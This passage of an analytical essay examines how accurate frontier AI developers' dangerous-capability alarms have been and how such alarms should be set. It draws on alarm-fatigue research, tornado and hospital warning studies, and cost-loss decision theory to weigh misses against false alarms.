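Whether the earlier cyber alarm, for GPT-5.3-Codex, was right depends on how a scorer reads it. In July 2025, OpenAI had found that ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on cyber tests and was below High. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution in February 2026, and rated Astra at the higher level, Critical, about seven months later. If the Astra rating is right, some OpenAI model had passed High by September 2026, and the February alarm was correct as a forecast that this would happen within seven months. Whether GPT-5.3-Codex itself had passed High remains unknown.

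### Filling in the four outcomes

The developers raised five alarms, counting each developer's threshold once. Anthropic raised one about weapons, Google raised one about cyber attacks, and OpenAI raised three, at its High threshold for biology and its High and Critical thresholds for cyber. GPT-5's biology rating repeats the alarm for ChatGPT agent, so it does not count separately.

| | Crossing | No crossing |
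|---|---|---|
| Alarm | One provisional hit: Astra at Critical cyber, on OpenAI's own verdict | None established |
| No alarm | None established | None established, though developers claim several |

The other four alarms cannot yet be placed in any cell. Google's should be the easiest to place. If the company's next full assessment finds that no model has reached the critical level, the alarm was false, although Google is again judging its own alarm.

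Whether Anthropic's alarm was right depends partly on the scoring window. More than 15 months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, a threshold that closely resembles the one behind the 2025 alarm. A scorer who allows two years and accepts Anthropic's verdict would record a hit. With a six-month window, the alarm remains unresolved, because nobody has shown whether Claude Opus 4 itself had reached the original threshold. OpenAI's biology alarm is unresolved for the same reason.

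Developers claim they were right not to raise an alarm in several cases. These include the verdicts on CB-2 and automated research, Anthropic's decision that Claude Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, and OpenAI's finding that ChatGPT agent was below High for cyber. No outside body has confirmed these claims with its own tests, and some of the cases could be misses.

The record therefore gives almost no information about error rates. Even if OpenAI's verdict on Astra is correct, the false-alarm ratio could be anywhere from 0%, if the other four alarms were true, to 80%, if all four were false. One hit and no known misses are consistent with a true hit rate as low as 5%, by the bound given earlier for records without errors. The false-alarm rate can't be calculated, because it requires a count of the windows in which no crossing occurred.

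### How measurable the published thresholds are

More of these alarms could be judged right or wrong if developers stated in advance what result would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined how far developers had done this by December 2025. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

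In their scheme, a company should state the highest risk it will accept and then translate this into measurable indicators. Some indicators track the danger from a model, and others track how well the safeguards work. If the danger passes a set value, the safeguards must reach a matching one. A framework written this way would give a scorer most of what they need to decide whether an alarm was due.

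The frameworks fell far short of this. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting indicators, the median was 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in that area would have scored only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

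These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low marks may be natural in such a young field. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the scores are partly out of date.

Some of the developers' reports on individual models do include numbers, such as the 2.8-fold threshold in Anthropic's planning trial. In another Anthropic trial, biologists with PhDs used a model to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Anthropic would treat the more dangerous level as ruled out if the biologists' protocols contained at least 1.8 critical failures on average. The actual average was 5.6, comfortably above that threshold. For other tests, Anthropic had no threshold to compare the score with. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a test of creative biology,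 compared with 0.14 for people with PhDs, but Anthropic treated this as weak evidence because it was unclear what score would indicate danger.

Even when an indicator is precise, the developer still judges its own results. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". They note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential records and define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. They recommend that the leading developers soon move to the second, at which auditors see more internal information and rely less on the company's statements. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

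To score alarms, an auditor would benefit most from a complete list of assessments, including those that raised no alarm. The list would supply the missing count of quiet windows if someone could also establish which models had crossed a threshold. The auditor could then randomly choose a few models with alarms and a few without, and commission the expensive tests that developers have little reason to run once they have reached a decision.

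## Alarm fatigue and the response to repeated false alarms

An alarm reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. A crossing counts towards the hit rate if the developer raised an alarm beforehand, whatever anyone did next. But people who have been through many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one or ignore it, which psychologists call alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Even good evaluations can cause it, because most alarms about rare events are false. Designers often make it worse by setting alarm thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this "fail-safe approach", which is common in safety-related workplaces.

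### Why people stop responding

Ignoring alarms can be rational. Suppose a needless response does as much harm as a missed event, and nobody can check an alarm before acting. People then make the fewest mistakes by ignoring every alarm if 25% are true, and by answering every alarm if 75% are true. If a missed event does far more harm than a needless response, answering alarms makes sense even when most are false.

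Many people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a habit known as probability matching. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students during a demanding task. For each student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched, and the other 10% answered nearly all of the alarms or almost none. When missing a true alarm and answering a false one are equally bad, matching does worse than an all-or-nothing rule. If a quarter of alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter of them responds correctly 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time.

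Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found more all-or-nothing behaviour. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. An alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and also flagged 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of true alarms from 10% to 90% by changing how common faults were. They told the students the system's error rates after a practice round and paid them partly by performance.

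When 10% of alarms were true, the students eventually answered an average of about 16% of all alarms, close to the 10% that probability matching would predict, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered almost all. Those who answered some mostly responded more often than matching would predict, answering 20% of alarms when 10% were true and 66% when half were true.

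Too many alarms at once can also overwhelm people, even when they trust every one. Stanton, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, cites a 1972 study in which a skilled operator faced seven simultaneous alarms. The operator never seemed to use more than four, and often used only one. Making each alarm more accurate would not help this operator much unless it also reduced the number of alarms.

False alarms can also affect how people respond when no alarm sounds. Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, doing nothing when it doesn't. In his account, false alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports this, because students left the silent system alone when at least 86% of silences were correct, regardless of how many false alarms they had experienced. But Manzey and colleagues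 also cite studies in which false alarms weakened reliance too.

Relying less on a warning system is sometimes useful. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* mentions a simulator study in which drivers who ignored an unreliable warning system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Staff at an AI developer could instead dismiss alarms but still treat the absence of an alarm as permission to release a model, in which case the developer's evaluations would never stop a release.

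### When people can check an alarm

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when Manzey and colleagues let people check alarms. In their second experiment, 80 students could look at a picture that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their other task. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, the students checked most of them, and nobody ignored 90% or more of the alarms. Students in that group made the right decision after 98% of alarms, compared with 87% in the group where 90% of alarms were true, because students in the latter group often acted without checking.

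The students seemed to worry more about misses than about needless responses, although the two counted equally toward their pay. Their caution reduced the amount of other work they did. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 19% less of it than similar groups had in the first experiment.

In a third experiment, with 60 students, checking an alarm took about 14 seconds, yet only three people ignored more than 80% of alarms. In a fourth, extra work from another task did change how people responded. All four experiments used volunteers in short sessions with small sums of money at stake, so they are weak evidence of how people respond after years of false alarms. But they suggest that people who can check an alarm with little effort may keep responding to it even if it is usually false.

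### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. About 75% of US warnings are false alarms, and forecasters issue a warning for about seven in ten tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 between areas with different false-alarm ratios, controlling for factors such as tornado strength and warning length. An increase of one standard deviation in an area's false-alarm ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect is large, but it is indirect evidence of fatigue, because casualty records don't show who heard a warning and ignored it.

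Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people, usually within a month of a tornado warning, what they had done in response. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have acted. Their estimates imply that a rise of ten percentage points in the ratio cuts the odds of taking any protective action by 18%, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing by 39%.

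This response is weaker than probability matching would produce. If the false-alarm ratio rose from 70% to 80%, the share of true warnings would fall from 30% to 20%, and people who matched their response rate to that share would respond a third less often. By the survey's estimate, if half the residents had taken some action before the rise, about 45% would do so afterwards.

Trainor and colleagues urge caution about their result, partly because residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 1 to 10, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. A county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' ratings once other factors were taken into account. If people had not noticed the false alarms, distrust is a doubtful explanation for their behaviour, and some other difference between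 the counties may explain it.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's false-alarm ratio nor its number of warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. Respondents guessed that about 39% of warnings were false, but the average in their counties was about 87%. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report taking action, the opposite of what we would expect from alarm fatigue.

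The surveys could have missed a real effect. They relied on people's memories, and the counties had issued an average of only about 13 warnings each over five years, so a county's false-alarm ratio was a rough measure of its warnings' reliability. After a false alarm, 44% of respondents said they would be more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

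Together, the tornado studies make some alarm fatigue likely, but its size is very uncertain. US forecasters have acted on the concern anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Because their skill had not changed, this reduced false alarms but also meant they missed more tornadoes and gave less notice.

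### Hospital alarms

Hospital staff hear far more alarms than the public does. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about patients' condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had faced more of these nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours. This is consistent with both distrust and overload, since nurses with many alarms may also be busier.

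A widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how a poor alarm can create a heavy burden. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model, sold by the hospital software company Epic, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a hit rate of 33%. Of its alarms, 12% were true.

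That 12% is close to the imaginary developer's 14%, but the developer catches 80% of crossings. The sepsis model's likelihood ratio is about 1.9, compared with the developer's 8. Many of the model's correct alarms were also of little use, because only 183 of them, covering 7% of sepsis cases, concerned patients whom clinicians had not treated in time. Wong and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure whether staff grew tired of them, so their results show only that the conditions for fatigue existed.

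### The L'Aquila predictions

Trying to calm the public after a false alarm can create a different danger. From January 2009, a swarm of small earthquakes around L'Aquila led to school evacuations. According to the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting, a local laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, issued a series of predictions, which the media said were based on radon gas measurements. He had no official backing, and at least two of his predictions, on 17 February and 30 March, were false alarms.

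The predictions caused widespread alarm, and officials tried to counter them by saying that nobody had a scientifically validated way to predict earthquakes, that such swarms were common in the region, and that the chance of a much larger earthquake remained small. On 31 March, the government's advisory commission on major risks concluded that a series of small earthquakes was not "a sure precursor of a strong event". The magnitude 6.3 L'Aquila earthquake struck six days later.

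The International Commission found no evidence that Giuliani had given the authorities a valid prediction of that earthquake. The officials were right that the chance of a large earthquake was small, but they did not convey how much the swarm had raised it. Residents could easily mistake a denial of Giuliani's predictions for an assurance of safety. Seven people who had attended the 31 March meeting were convicted of manslaughter in 2012, mainly over reassurances given to the public. An appeal court cleared six of them in 2014.

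The International Commission warns that a lack of information can encourage informal predictions and misinformation. An AI developer could face a similar situation if a former employee or outside researcher claimed, with little evidence, that one of its models was dangerous. The developer could correctly say that the claim was poorly supported, but it should also publish its own estimate of the risk. Otherwise, people may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

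### The hit rate after people respond

The effective hit rate is the share of crossings that lead to action. If people can't tell true alarms from false ones, they act on the same share of both, which can be written as *r*:

effective hit rate = *H* × *r*

Engineers sometimes make optimistic assumptions about *r*. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, writes that safety studies of industrial plants often assume, without real justification, that human response makes a plant ten times safer. This amounts to assuming that people respond properly 90% of the time. If that were true of the imaginary developer, its effective hit rate would be 80% × 90%, or 72%. If people matched probability instead, *r* would equal the share of alarms that are true, which is 14%, and the effective hit rate would be 80% × 14%, or about 11%.

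Suppose the developer switches to a system with a higher alert threshold, which has a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 1,000 windows, it produces 10 hits and about 10 false alarms, so about 51% of its alarms are true. People who match probability respond to about 51% of these alarms, so they act on 50% × 51%, or about 25%, of crossings. That is more than twice the share under the old system, even though the new one detects fewer crossings.

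The result depends on how people respond. The third row of the table uses the response rates of students who answered some alarms and ignored others in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. The rates for values between those tested are estimates.

| How people respond to alarms | Loud system (*H* = 80%, *F* = 10%) | Quiet system (*H* = 50%, *F* = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | 80% | 50% |
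| Match probability | 11% | 25% |
| Respond like the students who answered some alarms | 20% | 33% |
| Act only if most alarms are true | 0% | 50% |

The loud system leads to action on more crossings if people answer its alarms more than 62.5% as often as they answer the quiet system's, since 50% divided by 80% is 62.5%. Under probability matching, they would answer them only 28% as often. But people who check every alarm and act on the true ones would catch 80% of crossings with the loud system and 50% with the quiet one. Whether a developer should prefer the quiet system therefore depends heavily on whether people can check the alarms.

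The quiet system's silences are also less reassuring, because the chance of a crossing after a silence rises from 0.45% to 1.0%. That is still low, but a few conspicuous misses could make people distrust the system. In the second experiment, when students could check silences, they did so noticeably more often if 93% of silences were correct than if 98% were.

### How far this applies to AI developers

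Overload is unlikely to be the main problem with capability alarms. Developers raised only five public ones between May 2025 and August 2026, fewer than a nurse may hear in an hour. But teams that monitor models after release work in conditions much closer to those in the hospital studies, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists data overload among the difficulties they may face.

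Probability matching also applies poorly to capability alarms, because it depends on people knowing how often alarms are true. Students in the laboratory learned the rate from a hundred practice decisions with immediate feedback. People who respond to capability alarms have seen only a handful, and nobody has established whether most of those were right. They are more likely to rely on the developer's reputation and on whether anything bad seemed to happen after earlier alarms.

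That impression may be unfair to a developer whose safeguards worked. The tornado surveys show that people's impressions can differ greatly from the record, and that people define false alarms differently. Trainor and colleagues found that 41% of respondents described a false alarm as a reasonable warning of something that did not happen as predicted, while 35% described it as a warning without just cause. Similarly, when a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, some people could judge it honest and others alarmist.

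The 11% and 25% are also averages over many people, whereas a single chief executive or board may decide whether to delay a model. The effective hit rate is close to zero if that decision-maker belongs to the group that ignores nearly all alarms, but it may be close to the evaluation's own hit rate if they check every alarm. The figures suggest that unreliable alarms can lose much of their value, but they should not be used to predict how often a company will act.

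The burden of responding probably matters more for AI than it does in the experiments. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings from 1996 to 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. That is about $11.50 an hour, spread over everyone in the warned counties. With a capability alarm, much of the burden falls on one company, whose leaders may also decide whether the alarm is credible. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer that restricts a model risks its reputation and revenue, and may lose ground to less careful competitors. Its leaders would therefore have reasons to doubt an alarm even if no earlier alarm had been false.

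Alarm fatigue could also lead a company to make alarms rarer, even if it never ignores one. If its policy requires expensive safeguards after every alarm, its leaders may raise the alert threshold or narrow the definition of a crossing. Either change can be reasonable, as the tornado forecasters' decision may have been, but outsiders can judge it only if the company publishes how it expects the change to affect both misses and false alarms.

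Policymakers may fail to respond for reasons unrelated to fatigue. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed forecasts of when AI will be able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They write that decision-makers "have historically underused forecasts", partly because a probability alone does not show how a particular decision would change the outcome. This is a general observation, not a measurement of how often forecasts influenced policy. If it is right, making alarms more accurate will achieve little unless governments also know how to respond to them.

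Sarma and colleagues recommend tying forecasts to specific choices and agreeing in advance on observable triggers for reconsidering plans. One trigger they suggest is AI systems automating more than half of AI research. Developers' safety frameworks already partly do this by attaching safeguards to capability thresholds. Deciding on the response beforehand makes it harder for tired or reluctant leaders to dismiss an alarm, although they can still change the policy.

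### Keeping alarms credible

Letting people check an alarm has the best experimental support of any remedy. For AI, this means keeping a harder test ready for models that trigger an alarm and taking easy precautions while it runs. The laboratory comparison is imperfect because the students' check took seconds and was always right, while a trial with human participants may take weeks and still be inconclusive. Boards and regulators could commission such a test or see its results, but the public usually can't, so its trust depends more on whether an independent body has checked the alarm.

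Graded alerts can help even if nobody checks them. The imaginary developer's strong alarms precede 60% of crossings and are true 38% of the time, while its marginal alarms precede another 20% and are true about 5% of the time. If the developer labels the two kinds and people respond to each kind as often as it is true, they will act on 60% × 38% plus 20% × 5% of crossings, or about 24%. Without labels, they would act on 11%. The developer needs no new information to achieve this improvement, but the figures are calculated, not experimental, and the improvement would disappear if people ignored the labels.

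Responses can also vary in severity. O'Brien and colleagues describe measures ranging from blocking certain users and limiting how often people can use a model to removing particular features or shutting the model down. A marginal alarm could trigger an easily reversed limit on use, while a strong one could delay release. False alarms would then cause less disruption, which should make leaders more willing to respond to the next alarm.

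A probability is more precise than a label, and there is some experimental evidence that stating one helps people respond to warnings. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided whether to salt a town's roads using a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. They trusted the advice less when it produced more false alarms, but a modest cut in false alarms did not significantly increase how often they followed it. Adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions. AI developers would find it harder to state a probability because they don't know the base rate, but a range such as 5% to 30% would still be more informative than "cannot rule out".

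The case for explaining false alarms is weaker. Trainor and colleagues note that the US weather service had no mechanism for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. People who saw false alarms as justified tended to think they were less common, but this pattern did not hold in the fuller statistical analysis, and the study did not test the effect of giving people an explanation. An explanation could still keep people from remembering a correct alarm as a false one. The developer could say what it had found, what later tests showed, and whether the model lacked the capability or the safeguards had kept people from using it.

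## Setting the alarm threshold

The best alert threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. Weather forecasters weigh the two with the cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century. It shows which alarms are worth acting on and how low to set the threshold.

### The cost-loss rule

Someone who takes precautions pays a cost *C* whether or not the event happens. Someone who takes none loses *L* if it happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has probability *q*, doing nothing costs *qL* on average. As Richardson explains in *Predictability and economic value*, precautions are therefore the cheaper choice when

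*q* > *C*/*L*

The ratio *C*/*L* is called the cost-loss ratio. Richardson cites estimates of 3% for raisin growers and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. At 12.5%, a council should send out its gritting lorries whenever the chance of ice is above one in eight, even though many of those trips will be unnecessary.

For an AI developer, *C* might be the cost of delaying a model and building safeguards. *L* is the average harm those precautions would prevent if the model crossed the capability threshold. This average is much smaller than the worst-case harm, because most crossings would not lead to a catastrophe. Suppose a model past the threshold, released without safeguards, had a one in 200 chance of causing $200 billion of damage. *L* would then be $1 billion, and precautions costing $50 million would have a cost-loss ratio of 5%. The examples below use these invented figures.

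The rule assumes that precautions prevent the whole loss. If they prevented only half, they would avert $500 million and the ratio would double to 10%. The loss a developer can avert also depends on its competitors. When Google decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards, since its own model would then add little risk. Every developer can make this argument about the others, so they could all reject safeguards that would be worthwhile if everyone adopted them. Google acknowledges that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

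The imaginary developer faces a 14% chance of a crossing after an alarm and a 0.45% chance without one. With a ratio of 5%, it should take precautions only after an alarm. If the ratio were above 14%, precautions would not be justified even after an alarm, and if it were below 0.45%, they would be justified even without one. The evaluation can therefore change the decision only if the ratio is between 0.45% and 14%, which means the precautions cost between $4.5 million and $140 million.

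The average cost per assessment is the cost of precautions in windows under alarm plus the losses from missed crossings:

expected cost = *τC* + *p*(1 − *H*)*L*

With the evaluation, the expected cost per assessment is 0.0097*L*, or $9.7 million. Never taking precautions would cost $20 million, and always taking them would cost $50 million. A perfect warning system would cost $1 million, because the developer would pay for precautions only in the 2% of windows with a crossing. Compared with never taking precautions, the evaluation saves $10.3 million, which is 54% of the $19 million a perfect system would save.

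Richardson calls this percentage the value of a forecast and shows that it is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, where it equals *H* − *F* (70% here). A developer that reports only *H* − *F* is therefore reporting the highest value that any user gets from its evaluation. In one of Richardson's examples, heavy rain falls in 2% of cases and the forecasts' highest value for any user is about 60%, but the average over users with every ratio from 0 to 1 is only 6%.

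### The best point on a ROC curve

The same costs determine where the alert threshold should be. Suppose the developer lowers it slightly, so that the hit rate rises by Δ*H* and the false-alarm rate by Δ*F*. Each extra hit saves *L* − *C*, because the developer pays for precautions instead of suffering the loss. Each extra false alarm costs *C*. The savings are *p*Δ*H*(*L* − *C*) and the extra costs are (1 − *p*)Δ*FC*, and they balance when

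Δ*H*/Δ*F* = (1 − *p*)/*p* × *C*/(*L* − *C*)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. With a base rate of 2% and a cost-loss ratio of 5%, the right side is 49 × 5/95, or about 2.6. A good evaluation's curve is steep at first and then flattens, so the developer should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to 2.6.

Physicians use the same formula. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C* uses it to choose the liver-stiffness reading that should count as a sign of serious scarring. There, the harm of a false positive replaces *C* and the benefit of a true positive replaces *L* − *C*.

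The imaginary developer's strong alarms have a likelihood ratio of 30 and its marginal ones a ratio of 2.5. These ratios are also the slopes of the two parts of its ROC curve. Since 2.5 is just below the 2.6 needed to justify action, the developer should act only on strong alarms, which would cut its expected cost from $9.7 million to $9.6 million. The saving is small because costs change slowly near the best threshold. The average for all alarms can mislead, because 14% of them are true, well above the 5% needed to justify action, even though slightly less than 5% of the marginal ones are.

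An error in the base rate matters more. With the same costs, the best slope is 10.5 if the base rate is 0.5%, and 0.47 if it is 10%. At the 10% base rate, the developer should act on marginal alarms and perhaps on even lower scores. A developer should therefore lower its alarm threshold as crossings become more likely, even if its tests and costs stay the same.

Some people avoid estimating costs by choosing the threshold with the largest *H* − *F*, which physicians call Youden's index. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this method still implies a cost estimate, which varies with the base rate. It treats a miss as 49 times as bad as a false alarm at a base rate of 2%, but only nine times as bad at 10%. Lung cancer, for example, is more common in men than in women, but Smits finds it hard to imagine that a cancer specialist would care more about missing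 it in one sex than in the other.

A developer can improve its evaluation before anyone agrees on how bad false alarms and missed dangers are. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, acting on every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off minimizes expected loss, and the harm from each kind of error affects only where that cut-off should be.

### When people ignore alarms

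These calculations assume that people act on every alarm. If they act on only a share *r* of alarms, the expected cost is *rτC* + *p*(1 − *rH*)*L*. The table compares the loud system (*H* = 80%, *F* = 10%) with the quiet one (*H* = 50%, *F* = 1%) in this case.

| How people respond | Loud system, cost per assessment | Quiet system, cost per assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Act on every alarm | $9.7 million | $11.0 million |
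| Match probability | $18.6 million | $15.4 million |
| Check every alarm for $10 million and act on the true ones | $5.9 million | $10.7 million |
| Ignore every alarm | $20 million | $20 million |

If people answer every alarm, the loud system is cheaper (0.0097*L* compared with 0.0110*L*) because its extra hits save more than its extra false alarms cost. With probability matching, the quiet system is cheaper, and the loud system saves only $1.4 million compared with having no warnings. A perfectly reliable check costing $10 million makes the loud system the much better choice again, because false alarms no longer lead to $50 million of needless precautions.

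Roulston and Smith's *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* applies this problem to Aesop's fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, whenever they run to help, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10%. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false. In this version of the fable, his mistake was expecting the villagers to respond rationally.

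Roulston and Smith then let the response rate depend on the probability at which a forecaster issues warnings. In their simplest version, forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who warns at 30% gets a response 30% of the time. When precautions are very cheap compared with the loss, it is best to warn at about 58%, whereas the ordinary cost-loss rule would set the threshold close to zero. The UK's severe weather service used 60% for its early warnings, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify such a high threshold.

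They assumed this relationship between warnings and response, and they say the real one is poorly understood. In another version of the model with rare events and people who are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts costs by less than 5%, because forecasts certain enough to persuade people hardly ever occur. Crossings are rare too, so a developer should try to make alarms easier to check before it accepts more missed crossings to make alarms more credible.

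Switching an alarm on or off can also have its own cost. Molchan and Keilis-Borok point out that making the best decision at each moment then no longer gives the best strategy overall. For example, if a safeguard is expensive to build but cheap to maintain, it would make sense for a developer to keep it through the next few assessments even if they raise no alarm.

### When nobody can price the loss

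A developer can usually estimate the cost of a delay, but estimates of *L* could easily differ by a factor of 100. One alternative is to cap the false-alarm rate and catch as many crossings as possible within the cap. If the developer makes 12 assessments a year and can handle one false alarm, the cap should be about 8.5%. This rules out the loud system and allows the quiet one. The method doesn't require a base rate or an estimate of the loss, but it sets no limit on misses.

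A minimum hit rate does the reverse. A requirement of 80% would allow the loud system and rule out the quiet one. Stricter requirements can greatly increase false alarms. Suppose the ROC curve runs straight from the loud system's threshold to the top right corner. A hit rate of 95% would then come with a false-alarm rate of 77.5%, and the developer would be under alarm 78% of the time.

Both methods still imply an assumption about the cost-loss ratio. At a base rate of 2%, preferring the loud system to the quiet one makes sense only if the ratio is below 6.4%. Insisting on the 95% hit rate makes sense only if the ratio is 0.45% or less, and in that range permanent precautions would be at least as good.

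A third approach is to calculate the results for a range of cost-loss ratios and see whether the choice changes. Physicians do this with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = *pH* − (1 − *p*)*F* × *C*/(*L* − *C*)

Net benefit is the share of windows with a hit, minus a penalty for false alarms, measured in equivalent hits. The table shows the net benefit over 1,000 assessments. Never taking precautions always scores 0.

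| Cost-loss ratio | Loud system | Quiet system | Permanent precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 15.8 | 10.0 | 18.0 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 9.9 | 10.1 |
| 5% | 10.8 | 9.5 | −31.6 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 8.9 | −88.9 |
| 20% | −8.5 | 7.6 | −225 |

Permanent precautions are best when the ratio is below 0.45%, the loud system is best from 0.45% to 6.4%, and the quiet system is best from 6.4% to about 51%. Two people who put the ratio at 1% and 5% can therefore agree on the loud system without agreeing on the ratio. Smits makes a similar point about medical tests, where it may be enough to know which error is more important to avoid.

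The ranges depend on the base rate. If it were 0.5% instead of 2%, the loud system would be better than the quiet one only for ratios below about 1.6%, and these two people would disagree after all. The comparison also assumes that people respond to every alarm.

### The dispute over precaution

Some people argue that developers should tolerate a great many false alarms because the possible losses from dangerous AI are so large. The cost-loss rule supports this argument. Precautions that cost a thousandth of the loss they would avert are worthwhile even when 998 of every 1,000 alarms are false. Many false alarms alone therefore don't show that the threshold was too low.

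The rule may understate their case. Richardson notes that it assumes people care only about average costs in the long run. This is reasonable for a council that grits its roads every winter, but if society never recovered from a catastrophe, there would be no later years to average the loss over. A developer also bears the full cost of a delay, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the imaginary developer expected to bear only a tenth of the loss, its own cost-loss ratio would be 50%, and it would ignore even its strong alarms, which are true 38% of the time.

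The opposing argument is that if people can raise their estimate of the loss without limit, the cost-loss ratio approaches zero and precautions seem justified for every model. The evaluation then has no effect on any decision. People also can't learn from a permanent alarm when the danger has increased, and in Roulston and Smith's model they stop responding to it. Precautions can also do harm. Holding back a model that finds security flaws may leave defenders exposed, and a careful developer that slows down may be overtaken by a careless one. If someone treats those losses as unlimited too, the ratio has no meaning.

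The second argument is decisive against unlimited losses, but not against very large ones. In the example, possible damage of $200 billion gave a ratio of 5% because most crossings would not lead to it. If the possible damage were $2 trillion, the ratio would be 0.5%, and the alarm would still barely affect the decision. If it were $20 trillion, the developer should take the $50 million precautions permanently. Alarms would then matter for more drastic measures, costing between about $450 million and $14 billion. Very large losses are therefore a reason to make cheap safeguards permanent and use alarms to decide on expensive ones.

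As a compromise, safety regulators in other industries require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". If a risk falls between broadly acceptable and unacceptable, the company must add safeguards unless their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. In Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, experts moderately supported this principle for AI, with an average rating of 0.90 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

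If "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times the benefit, the imaginary developer would have to act whenever the chance of a crossing exceeded 0.5% instead of 5%. This strongly favours caution, but the developer could still go without extra precautions when there was no alarm. The multiple is a value judgement, and people can debate it more productively once the developer has stated it.

### Matching the response to the probability

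A developer with a single alert threshold and a single response has to choose between overreacting and doing nothing. Woo (2017), in *Quantitative Protocols for Decision-Making in Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, criticises a similar habit in seismology of treating the decision as whether or not to evacuate. A general evacuation is so expensive that hardly any forecast could justify it. Earthquake drills, extra monitoring and bringing forward planned safety work cost much less, and a chemical plant can temporarily reduce its stock of hazardous materials.

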